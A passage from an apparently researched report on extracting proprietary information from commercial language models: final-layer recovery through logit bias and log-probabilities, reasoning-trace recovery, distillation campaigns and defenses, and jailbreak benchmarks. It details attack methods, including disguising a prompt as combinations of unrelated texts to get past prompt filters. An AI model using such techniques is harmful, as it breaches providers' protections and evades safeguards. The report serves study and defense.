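| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices matched the true weights with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. The researchers write in the paper's text that the matrix attack worked on all five models, but in its results table they write that they did not carry it out on the other three, to protect the weights. In their blog post, they mention recovering the final layer only for ada and babbage, so two is the safer count of recovered matrices.

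Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. The guess is reasonable, but it relies on a convention that babbage-002, with a width of 1,536, does not follow. The figures that OpenAI confirmed for Carlini and colleagues remain private and concern other versions of the model, so they do not show whether the guess is right.

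Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used around 7 billion weights for each token, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. This estimate is much less certain than the width, since models of similar size can have different widths. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights and a width of 1,600, while the slightly smaller Pythia 1.4B has a width of 2,048. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the total could be far higher than the number in use.

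### A signature for auditors

Finlayson and colleagues call the set of all logit vectors that a model can produce the model's image. Models with different final matrices almost always have different images, even at the same width. An auditor who knows the images of several candidate models can therefore tell which one produced a full set of probabilities, without knowing the prompt. In a test on Pythia 70M, an output from one training checkpoint fit that checkpoint's image but not those of neighboring checkpoints.

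This could help customers check what a service is running. If the probabilities for a fixed prompt change while the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new image suggests a change to the final matrix. An auditor could also compare images to find a company that sells access to an open-weight model in breach of its license, although the company could avoid a match by retraining the model slightly.

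Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers. They recommend no change to interfaces and note that a competitor cannot use the width to improve its own model. Their argument is strong for the width and the image but weaker for full probabilities, which they acknowledge can make other attacks easier, including the recovery of hidden prompts.

### One layer of many

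The final matrix contains only a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, it has 131 million weights, just under 2 percent of the total. In LLaMA 65B, it has 262 million, or 0.4 percent. The share falls with size because larger models have more and wider layers but still only one final matrix.

The method works because the last step of the computation multiplies by a fixed matrix. It cannot simply continue to the next layer, because the layers before the last step contain nonlinear operations, which do not preserve the simple combinations in the toy table. In their blog post, Carlini and colleagues say that one nonlinear operation is enough to break the attack, and that extending it directly to the whole model is probably impossible. They do not rule out a different kind of attack.

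A copy of the final matrix cannot run as a language model, because it converts hidden states into logits but lacks the layers that compute hidden states from a prompt. The attack returns only a transformed version of this matrix, so it does not recover training text either. The researchers see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but they suggest it might help with other attacks, for example by revealing which weights change when a customer fine-tunes the model.

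Large models often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which might also help an attacker determine the unknown transformation. Among the infinitely many matrices that fit the logits, only one should consist entirely of values the format allows. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, though particular cases could be easier.

### What changed after disclosure

Carlini and colleagues report that some of them thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the providers in December. After the 90-day disclosure period, Google limited the use of log-probabilities together with logit bias, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

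Soon after OpenAI's change, a user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* found that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. According to a post in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the interface also began returning the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top 5. These 20 can reveal less than the earlier 5 because users can no longer choose which tokens to see, and the visible tokens vary from prompt to prompt.

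The restriction does not rule out the slower method that uses the bias alone. Finlayson and colleagues point out that anyone who already knows a model's image needs to measure the scores of only about *h* tokens to calculate the rest. One attacker could do the expensive work of finding the image and publish it for others. But the image changes when the provider retrains the final matrix, so someone would have to find it again for each new model.

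Removing the bias completely would stop both forms of the attack, but customers who use it to control what the model writes would lose that control. Letting them supply a list of banned tokens instead would preserve some of it. Providers could also add noise to the scores, which makes the scores less useful. Another option is to change the architecture so that the logits are no longer confined to a small space, but this usually means training a new model.

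Carlini and colleagues also describe a way to disguise the width. They added extra columns to the final matrix of the smallest GPT-2 and fed them random noise too weak to affect its predictions, which made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. An outsider's estimate of a newer commercial model's width would therefore need confirmation from the provider.

### What commercial interfaces still return

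Access to logit bias and log-probabilities now depends on the model as well as the provider. In July 2026, OpenAI's help page on logit bias still described the control. A user in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* reports receiving the top 20 log-probabilities unaffected by any bias, as the 2024 change would imply. The same user found that the bias didn't affect the chosen tokens either, which contradicts the help page and may have been a temporary fault. Some reasoning models reject requests for log-probabilities entirely, as the error message for GPT-5.2 showed.

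Reports about Google's Gemini also differ. The documentation survey mentioned earlier lists up to 20 alternatives per token, but in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* a developer received an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Google's own interface may behave differently. Anthropic's Claude returns no probabilities, according to Liu and colleagues.

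Log-probabilities remain available for some commercial models, but the attack on ada and babbage also needed a bias that changed the returned scores. OpenAI had stopped offering the two together by March 2024. Forum posts are weak evidence about any particular model in late 2026, and a provider can change its interface without notice.

### What the top scores leave unknown

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (May 2026) calculates how much uncertainty remains about the next token after a given prompt when an interface returns only the top scores.

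In the three-token example from the beginning, the logits were 5 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 1 for "roof". Suppose that the interface shows only the two highest logits. The user knows that the logit for "roof" is at most 3, because otherwise it would be in the list. Its probability could therefore be anything from zero to that of a token tied with "sofa", which is 10.7 percent. In general, if *M* tokens are hidden, *τ* is the lowest visible logit and *Z* is the sum of exp(*zᵢ*) over the visible tokens, the hidden tokens can have a total probability of up to

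*U = M · exp(τ) / (Z + M · exp(τ))*

*U* is also the most that two distributions fitting the visible scores can differ in the probability they assign to the same set of tokens.

*U* is usually large because the calculation allows each of the more than 100,000 hidden tokens to be as likely as the least likely visible one. The researchers measured *U* on a small Qwen3 model they had trained to solve mathematics problems. It averaged 0.908 with 20 visible scores and was still 0.809 with 100.

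These figures assume that the interface returns logits. If it returns log-probabilities, the user can add up the visible probabilities and subtract the total from one. In the three-token example, this gives the probability of "roof" exactly. With many hidden tokens, it gives their combined probability but not each token's share. The remaining uncertainty averaged 0.176 with 20 visible scores, well below the 0.908 for logits, so services that return log-probabilities are much less protected.

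An attacker may also know which open-weight model the provider started from. By assuming that further training changed each hidden logit by only a limited amount, the researchers reduced *U* from 0.908 to between 0.492 and 0.752, depending on the limit. But in the model they trained themselves, the changes exceeded even the loosest limit at 21 percent of the positions they checked.

The uncertainty calculation treats each prompt separately, so it does not cover attackers who choose prompts adaptively or use relationships between the answers, as Carlini and colleagues did. It also does not measure how well someone could copy the model's abilities. When the researchers trained a second model on the top scores for mathematics prompts, it acquired 12 percent of the original's improvement on a mathematics test. Training on full logits gave 56 percent. Training on the original's written solutions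 gave 96 percent, so hiding scores does little to prevent distillation from ordinary text answers.

The visible scores can also leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, many input attributes that the user's question did not ask about. For some of these attributes, 100 examples were enough to train a predictor. This leak affects the confidentiality of the input but reveals no more of the model's weights.

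### Learning the whole distribution

Other researchers have studied whether someone could reproduce all of a model's probabilities without finding its weights. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the low-rank argument from single tokens to longer stretches of text. They made a matrix with a row for each opening text and columns for the possible continuations. Each entry is the model's score for a particular next token after that opening and continuation.

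If this matrix had an exact rank of 500, the model's behavior after any opening would be a combination of its behavior after 500 others. The researchers used up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations, and found that the matrix was approximately low rank in a wide range of open models. This pattern appeared only once training had begun, and the narrow final layer does not explain it.

They used it to continue a prompt without sending that prompt to the model. They expressed the prompt as a combination of unrelated or meaningless texts, queried OLMo 1B on those texts, and combined the results into a coherent continuation. They note that this might get around filters that inspect prompts.

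Golowich, Liu and Shetty prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) that an algorithm can learn any model with sufficiently low approximate rank in polynomial time. The queries and computation it needs therefore grow no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. The algorithm produces a new program that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the original model, but it does not recover that model's weights.

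The proof is consistent with the result cited by NIST that copying a model exactly is intractable in general, because the proof assumes a special structure and much better access. The attacker must be able to submit any text and get the log-probability of every possible next token. Text samples alone would not be enough in the worst case, since even rank-2 models can encode problems that researchers believe are intractable to learn from samples. Commercial services that return at most 20 log-probabilities do not provide this access, and withdrawing the logit bias option removes the known way to recover the rest.

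The proof also requires stronger structure than the researchers measured. It needs the approximation error to fall at least as fast as 1/*d*ᶜ as the rank *d* increases, for some large constant *c*. In their test on OLMo 2 1B, *c* was about 0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times as high, while doubling the rank would be enough if *c* were 1. The researchers regard their assumption as matching the measurements except for this exponent, but the exponent determines whether the guarantee applies to a real model.

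They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million weights that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced mostly readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

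## Copying a model's abilities and its hidden reasoning

A competitor can produce a functional copy of a commercial model, meaning one that does the same tasks about as well, by training a model on the original's written answers. This form of distillation requires neither the original's weights nor its full output probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls the original the "teacher" and the copy the "student".

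### How the student learns

The student is usually a model that already handles language well, often an open-weight one. For each question *x*, the developer takes the teacher's answer, a sequence of tokens *y₁ … yₙ*, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*loss = −(1/n) · Σ log P_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*

Ordinary training reduces the same quantity on text from the web, so the only change is that the teacher wrote the text. Seeing the teacher's probabilities would give the student more information. In the earlier example, "mat" had a probability of 86.7 percent and "sofa" 11.7 percent. A student that sees only text will usually see "mat" and needs many samples to learn that "sofa" is a reasonable second choice. Text alone can still be enough. In the mathematics experiment from the previous section, written solutions transferred 96 percent of the original model's improvement.

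A teacher can also help without supplying answers to imitate. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher grades them, and the developer trains the student to favor the kind that got high grades. Alternatively, the teacher can write practice tasks for the student to solve.

The student's weights can be entirely different from the teacher's. In an experiment described below, the teacher has 14 billion weights and the student 7 billion, so the two sets could not match. Parameter recovery, by contrast, yields some of the true weights but not a model that can answer questions.

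How good a copy has to be depends on its purpose. A student can match its teacher in accuracy, or how often it is right, without matching it in fidelity, or how often the two agree. Carlini and colleagues took these terms from work led by Matthew Jagielski. If teacher and student each get 90 of 100 exam questions right but miss different ones, they are equally accurate but agree on only 80. That student would satisfy a commercial rival. The rival would also discard any of the teacher's wrong answers it could spot before training, which raises accuracy and lowers fidelity. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the teacher through its copy, for example to find inputs on which the teacher fails.

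### Whether copying is an attack on internals

Training-data extraction and parameter recovery reveal information that the provider withheld. Distillation from ordinary answers does not, because the student model learns only from answers the provider sent to a customer. The customer may have broken a contract, but has learned almost nothing about the training data, weights or architecture. However, the provider no longer has sole possession of the abilities it was protecting by keeping the weights private.

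Several providers of reasoning models show customers only the answer and a summary of the steps that led to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the hidden reasoning "protected reasoning" and defines it as the model's internal record for working through a task. Someone who obtains this record has something that the provider deliberately withheld. It can also include steps that the answer leaves out, so a student model may learn more from it. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, outside researchers recovered such reasoning from commercial models in 2026. Anthropic claims that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, did the same with Claude.

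Hidden reasoning is unusual among model internals because the model writes it for each request and does not store it in the weights. Recovering one trace reveals how the model handled one request. In that respect, a trace is more like a leaked system prompt than a memorized book. It can also contain a customer's information. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has closed a route that could have exposed another user's hidden reasoning.

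When a model is asked to explain its answer, it writes a new piece of text that may not match what it did when it first answered, though the text could still be good training material. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts, allegedly from DeepSeek, that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

### The allegations of 2026

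Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorized if it happens within a company or under a permissive license. Distillation is not illegal, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times from November 2026. However, the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. The disputes of 2026 are therefore about whether companies had permission to distill a model, whether they hid it, and on what scale they did it.

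On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and says the companies bought access through resellers. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges, in a letter to two US senators reported by Asia Times.

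Anthropic describes its evidence but has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. It says that it linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other firms saw the same actors on their own platforms. Some of the details are specific enough to be strong evidence if accurate. Anthropic reports that the metadata of one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the MiniMax campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, and it also argues for export controls on chips in the same post.

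Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

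The agencies' account of DeepSeek lists the models and skills it allegedly targeted but includes no logs or account records. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before most of the twelve existed, and OpenAI did not release one of them, GPT-5, until August 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the entries, but the agencies do not say which of the twelve it used to train each version. These gaps make the detailed allegations hard to evaluate, though they do not refute the general charge of distillation.

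OpenAI published its main account on September 30, describing a July campaign to extract protected reasoning. The campaign peaked on July 24 and 25 with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more for security reasons. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* quotes the company as saying that the requests were attempts and "not necessarily successful". OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

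Moonshot denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Fudan University (2026) had published a similar view in May, that US companies had recast an accepted industry technique as theft. This defense answers the complaint about distillation itself, but not the complaints about fraudulent accounts and attempts to obtain withheld reasoning. Chinese officials partly conceded this distinction in July. According to the Reuters investigation, they told US officials that they were open to acting where conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

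A later allegation has even less public support. In October, The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support this claim, and that similar outputs do not prove it. Two models can resemble each other because they trained on the same public text, which now includes much chatbot output. Shared mistakes would be better evidence than shared correct answers, because a model could have learned the correct answers elsewhere.

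### What distillation contributes

Some researchers have distilled models openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, many of which describe the practice. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These documents show that distillation is common and can start from a few thousand answers, but they do not confirm the covert campaigns.

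Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outsiders cannot settle this by counting exchanges, because the effect of 13 million exchanges depends on which exchanges the developer kept, how it trained on them, and what its model could already do.

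ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, says it chose not to distill. IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026) carries a speech by Zhu Wenjia, who leads part of the company's model training. Zhu said that distillation is the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within a few months, and that a large amount of good distilled data raises a model's abilities quickly. But he said the improvement hides whether the team's earlier work on the model was any good, so the team learns less about building models. He also expected distillation to lose value as models' reasoning becomes harder to read. Zhu was defending his employer's strategy and conceded that ByteDance trails the leading laboratories, so he is not a neutral source, but his account of distillation's appeal and limits is plausible.

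### Why single queries look innocent

Dividing the reported requests by the number of accounts gives a sense of what the providers saw. The third row covers customer requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude, and comes from Tom's Hardware's summary of a September report by Anthropic.

| Accuser and accused | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Several campaigns | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 667 |
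| Anthropic: Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Anthropic: Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI: unnamed users, some linked to Moonshot | July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

The Alibaba figure comes to about 26 requests per account per day, which a programmer could send in a morning. Four requests in two days is fewer than many casual users send. A few accounts may have been much busier than average, but per-account usage limits would not have stopped a campaign that sent so few requests from each account.

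The prompts need not look suspicious either. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw at scale, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic says the campaign became visible only when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns.

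As in dataset inference, the evidence comes from pooling many weak signals, and legitimate use can produce the same pattern. A company that runs a product on Claude may send the same template thousands of times a day. But it has no reason to spread that traffic across false identities, so coordination between accounts is better evidence of copying than repeated prompts are.

A provider that judged accounts one at a time would flag many innocent ones. If it had 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them belonging to distillers, a detector that caught every distiller but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other accounts would flag about 99,800 innocent ones. Only 19 percent of the flagged accounts would then belong to distillers. Combining accounts that share a payment method or a network can reduce these errors, but the evidence on how well this works comes from the providers, who do not publish false-positive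 rates with their totals of banned accounts.

Banning accounts also has limited effect if replacements are easy to get. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic now says that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, and that early evidence suggests its newer safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The same article cites reports that the distillers then turned to OpenAI, whose defenses they considered looser, so part of the reduction may reflect distillers switching providers.

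### OpenAI's tests of its own defenses

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, reports how well its newer models keep their reasoning hidden. In the main test, automated attackers adapted to the model's responses and tried to recover its reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded on average 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKdiario adds that OpenAI used six attacker models, and that success at recovering the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

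If these rates applied to each attempt, a campaign of 16,000 requests would have recovered about 8,640 traces from the older model. It would recover 32 from the newer one, or 144 if the attackers switched to the current request, where the defenses are slightly weaker. That would be a large improvement, and detection might end the campaign sooner.

However, OpenAI reported these figures itself and chose the attackers. An average over attacks that a company has thought of gives little assurance about others, and OpenAI described the method used in July as novel. The comparison also changes the model and the safeguards together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The 54.0 percent figure is in some ways more convincing, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how badly its flagship product performed. OKdiario reports that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements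 to GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also studied whether stealing a model's hidden reasoning gives an advantage over using only its visible output. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries, and interactions with software tools that users normally see. The other had the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI compared the two on cybersecurity tests because it was concerned that dangerous skills might transfer to a model without safeguards.

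After the first round of training, the student with exact traces usually did better. OKdiario reports that after a further round of reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the most computation tested per answer, and fell behind when they had less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only that the advantage persisted at higher computation budgets. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but the results after reinforcement learning are less clear-cut than its emphasis on this protection might suggest.

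That conclusion is reasonable for a distiller with a lot of compute. But the study measures what the hidden traces add to the visible material, which a provider has to show customers. Even if the provider hid the reasoning perfectly, distillers would still have everything used to teach the student trained without the traces.

### Changing the answers

A provider could instead try to make the visible answers less useful for training. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine versions of this idea. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, which answered 10,000 questions on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang altered the answers in a different way for each version, trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result, and compared it with a student trained on unaltered answers. His measure of a defense was

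*distillation effectiveness = score of student trained on defended answers / score of student trained on original answers*

A value of 1 means that the defense had no effect, and a low value means that it protected the teacher.

Three of the defenses had another model paraphrase the answers, which was meant to obscure the teacher's writing style. A student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, slightly more than the 67.8 percent scored by a student trained on the original answers. This is unsurprising, because rewording a correct solution doesn't make it wrong.

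Three more defenses replaced 5, 15 or 30 percent of the answers with plausible wrong ones. At 30 percent, the student's score for general conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its mathematics and programming scores barely changed. It solved 93.9 percent of the 164 programming problems, compared with 91.5 percent without the defense, a difference of only four problems. A provider that replaced 30 percent of answers for everyone would also be giving wrong answers to paying customers.

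Cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens had little effect. The only defense with a large effect was returning the final answer without the reasoning, which reduced the student's mathematics score to 31.4 percent, an effectiveness of 0.46. Programming scores fell little, if at all, presumably because a working program already contains the reasoning. The other 26 effectiveness values across the nine defenses and three tests were between 0.93 and 1.03, and Jiang concludes that defenses of this type are generally insufficient to prevent distillation.

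This experiment removed more reasoning than commercial providers do. Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate thinking mode, so the defense deleted the worked solution that a customer would ordinarily read and that a student or engineer needs to check an answer. A service that hides its private reasoning but still explains its answers gives a distiller much of what this defense removed.

The measure compares two trained students without subtracting what the student could do before training, which makes values near 1 harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already capable, so its scores could stay high under any defense even if it learned little from the teacher. The fall to 31.4 percent may also partly reflect damage to that existing ability, because training on bare answers may have taught the student to stop working through problems. An attacker could avoid this by having the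 student write its own steps toward each known answer.

Jiang tested only an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. He points out that a defense that fails against this attacker will also fail against a cleverer one, so the negative results are fairly robust, at least for a teacher and student from the same model family. The positive result for removing reasoning is less certain, because a cleverer attacker might get around that defense.

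Subtler defenses rewrite the teacher model's reasoning or change how it selects words, to try to keep its answers correct while making them poor training material. This is difficult because text clear enough to help a person is usually clear enough to teach a model. Attackers who adapt their training to such a defense can also recover substantially more than those who do not, so a test against a student model trained without adapting will overstate how well the defense works.

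The three US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter responses only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but any honest customer the detector flags would unknowingly get worse answers. If the alterations resemble Jiang's, they may not harm the distiller much.

### How many queries the attacker can afford

A claim that a defense works needs a number attached, because a distiller can make up for less useful answers by collecting more of them. If the distiller needs *m* useful examples, a fraction *f* of the answers remain useful, and each account can send *q* requests before the provider bans it, then

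*accounts needed = m / (f · q)*

If *m* is 10,000, the number of examples in Jiang's experiment, and each account makes 667 requests, the distiller needs 15 accounts when there is no defense. If the provider corrupts 30 percent of the answers and the distiller can recognize the bad ones, as is often possible in mathematics and programming, the distiller needs 22. If only 1 percent of the answers are useful, the distiller needs 1,500, still a small part of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February. If the provider also catches each account after four requests, the distiller needs 250,000, which may cost more than the data are worth.

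A defense that stops one distiller can therefore be useless against another. Someone copying a narrow skill, like the judge of text quality that Sun and colleagues trained, may need only a few thousand examples, and no plausible limit on accounts would prevent that. Copying a leading model's ability to carry out long programming tasks probably takes millions of exchanges, so a 99 percent reduction could matter a great deal. Anyone testing a defense should therefore report how many queries the attacker made, how many answers reached the student, and what the student could do before training on them.

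## What general safety and security benchmarks measure

Developers, buyers and regulators compare models with evaluation suites, which are fixed collections of tests with scoring rules. How testers arrive at a suite's "privacy" or "security" score determines which of the attacks described so far it covers. Several research suites check for memorized text, but tests for membership inference, parameter recovery and distillation are hard to find outside specialized benchmarks.

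A suite's coverage of an attack can be direct, indirect or nominal. It is direct if testers carry out the attack and score whether it succeeded, for instance by comparing the output with the page of a novel they tried to extract. It is indirect if they score an output that the attack could produce, such as someone's home address, without checking where the output came from. It is nominal if the suite's documentation only mentions the attack, as a risk or as something out of scope.

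Suppose a model answers a question with a phone number. A tester using an indirect measure records a privacy failure whether the model memorized the number, copied it from the prompt or made it up. A tester using a direct measure compares the number with the training data or a reference text, and records a successful extraction only if it matches.

### What AILuminate scores

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early draft of the benchmark, with 13 hazard categories and 43,090 test prompts covering seven of them. Vidgen and colleagues warned against using the draft to assess real systems. The full benchmark has 12 categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and intellectual property, and more than 24,000 prompts in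 each language. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps the rest secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

Testers send the system one prompt and collect one reply. A group of judge models then labels whether the reply violates the benchmark's standard. The grade depends on how the system's share of violating replies compares with a reference model's. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) rates a system "Very Good" if its share is at most half the reference's and "Fair" if it is between 1.5 and 3 times the reference's. If the reference model violates the standard on 10 percent of prompts, a system at 4 percent is Very Good and one at 20 percent is Fair.

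The judges assess only the content of the reply, not the user's intent or how the user obtained it. This rule is sensible for a safety benchmark, because a stranger's address can do the same harm whatever its source. But it makes the privacy category an indirect measure of extraction at best. The judges have no list of what the model trained on, so they cannot tell a memorized address from an invented one. The intellectual-property category has the same limitation.

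### The gap under attack

MLCommons also publishes a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a system's replies become when testers disguise their requests. Goel and colleagues released the first version, v0.5, on October 15, 2025. They took 1,200 AILuminate prompts and sent them to 39 open-weight text models, then rewrote each prompt with a series of known jailbreak techniques and sent the results to the same models. The main score is

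*resilience gap = share of safe replies before attack − share of safe replies under attack*

These were the averages over the 39 models:

| Hazard | Safe before attack | Safe under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 85.15% | 63.81% | 21.34 points |
| Intellectual property | 88.13% | 65.87% | 22.26 points |
| All twelve hazards | 79.89% | 60.07% | 19.81 points |

Thirty-five of the models received a lower grade under attack, 29 by one grade and six by two. The gap for privacy is close to the average, so the jailbreaks worked about as well on privacy prompts as on the others.

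The size of the gap is less certain than the reported figures imply. Goel and colleagues used a single judge model for this version and tested it on 921 items that they had altered with the attack techniques. It passed 17.1 percent of the violating replies and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of the acceptable ones. If it had made errors at that rate on ordinary prompts too, the reported share of violating replies before the attack would have been at least 29.7 percent. It was 20.1 percent, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer acceptable replies on ordinary prompts. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the judge wrongly flagging more replies when the prompts looked like attacks.

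MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. In February, v0.7 appeared instead, as a method for choosing attacks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. The method sorts jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model, so that testers can justify which ones they include. The paper's table of contents lists five kinds of attack as out of scope: conversations over several turns, compromised training, weaknesses in infrastructure, prompt injection through outside channels, and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering. Extraction and membership inference are not among these exclusions.

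Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported the first full results in October, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and included results from eleven attacks. Under attack, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. If the overall figure weights each model equally, the average gap for the five larger models was about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The researchers caution that these three may have misunderstood the disguised prompts or refused because a prompt looked like a jailbreak, and that the judges may have erred.

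The models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed, so the fall in the average gap from 19.81 to 7.57 points does not show that models improved within a year. Results for single hazards are also coarse. With 24 privacy prompts, one more unsafe reply changes a model's rate before attack by 4.2 points.

The scope statement for version 1.0 comes closest to an explicit exclusion. It says the study does not evaluate "system-prompt extraction, training-time attacks, model-weight modification, data poisoning attacks" or attacks that need access to the model's internal states. System-prompt extraction targets text in the model's context, not in its weights. The statement mentions neither training-data extraction nor membership inference. The rule against attacks that need internal access does not exclude them either, because the benchmark assumes an attacker who controls only the prompt, as most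 extraction attempts do. Maple and colleagues describe the listed limits as applying to this release, not to the benchmark's future development.

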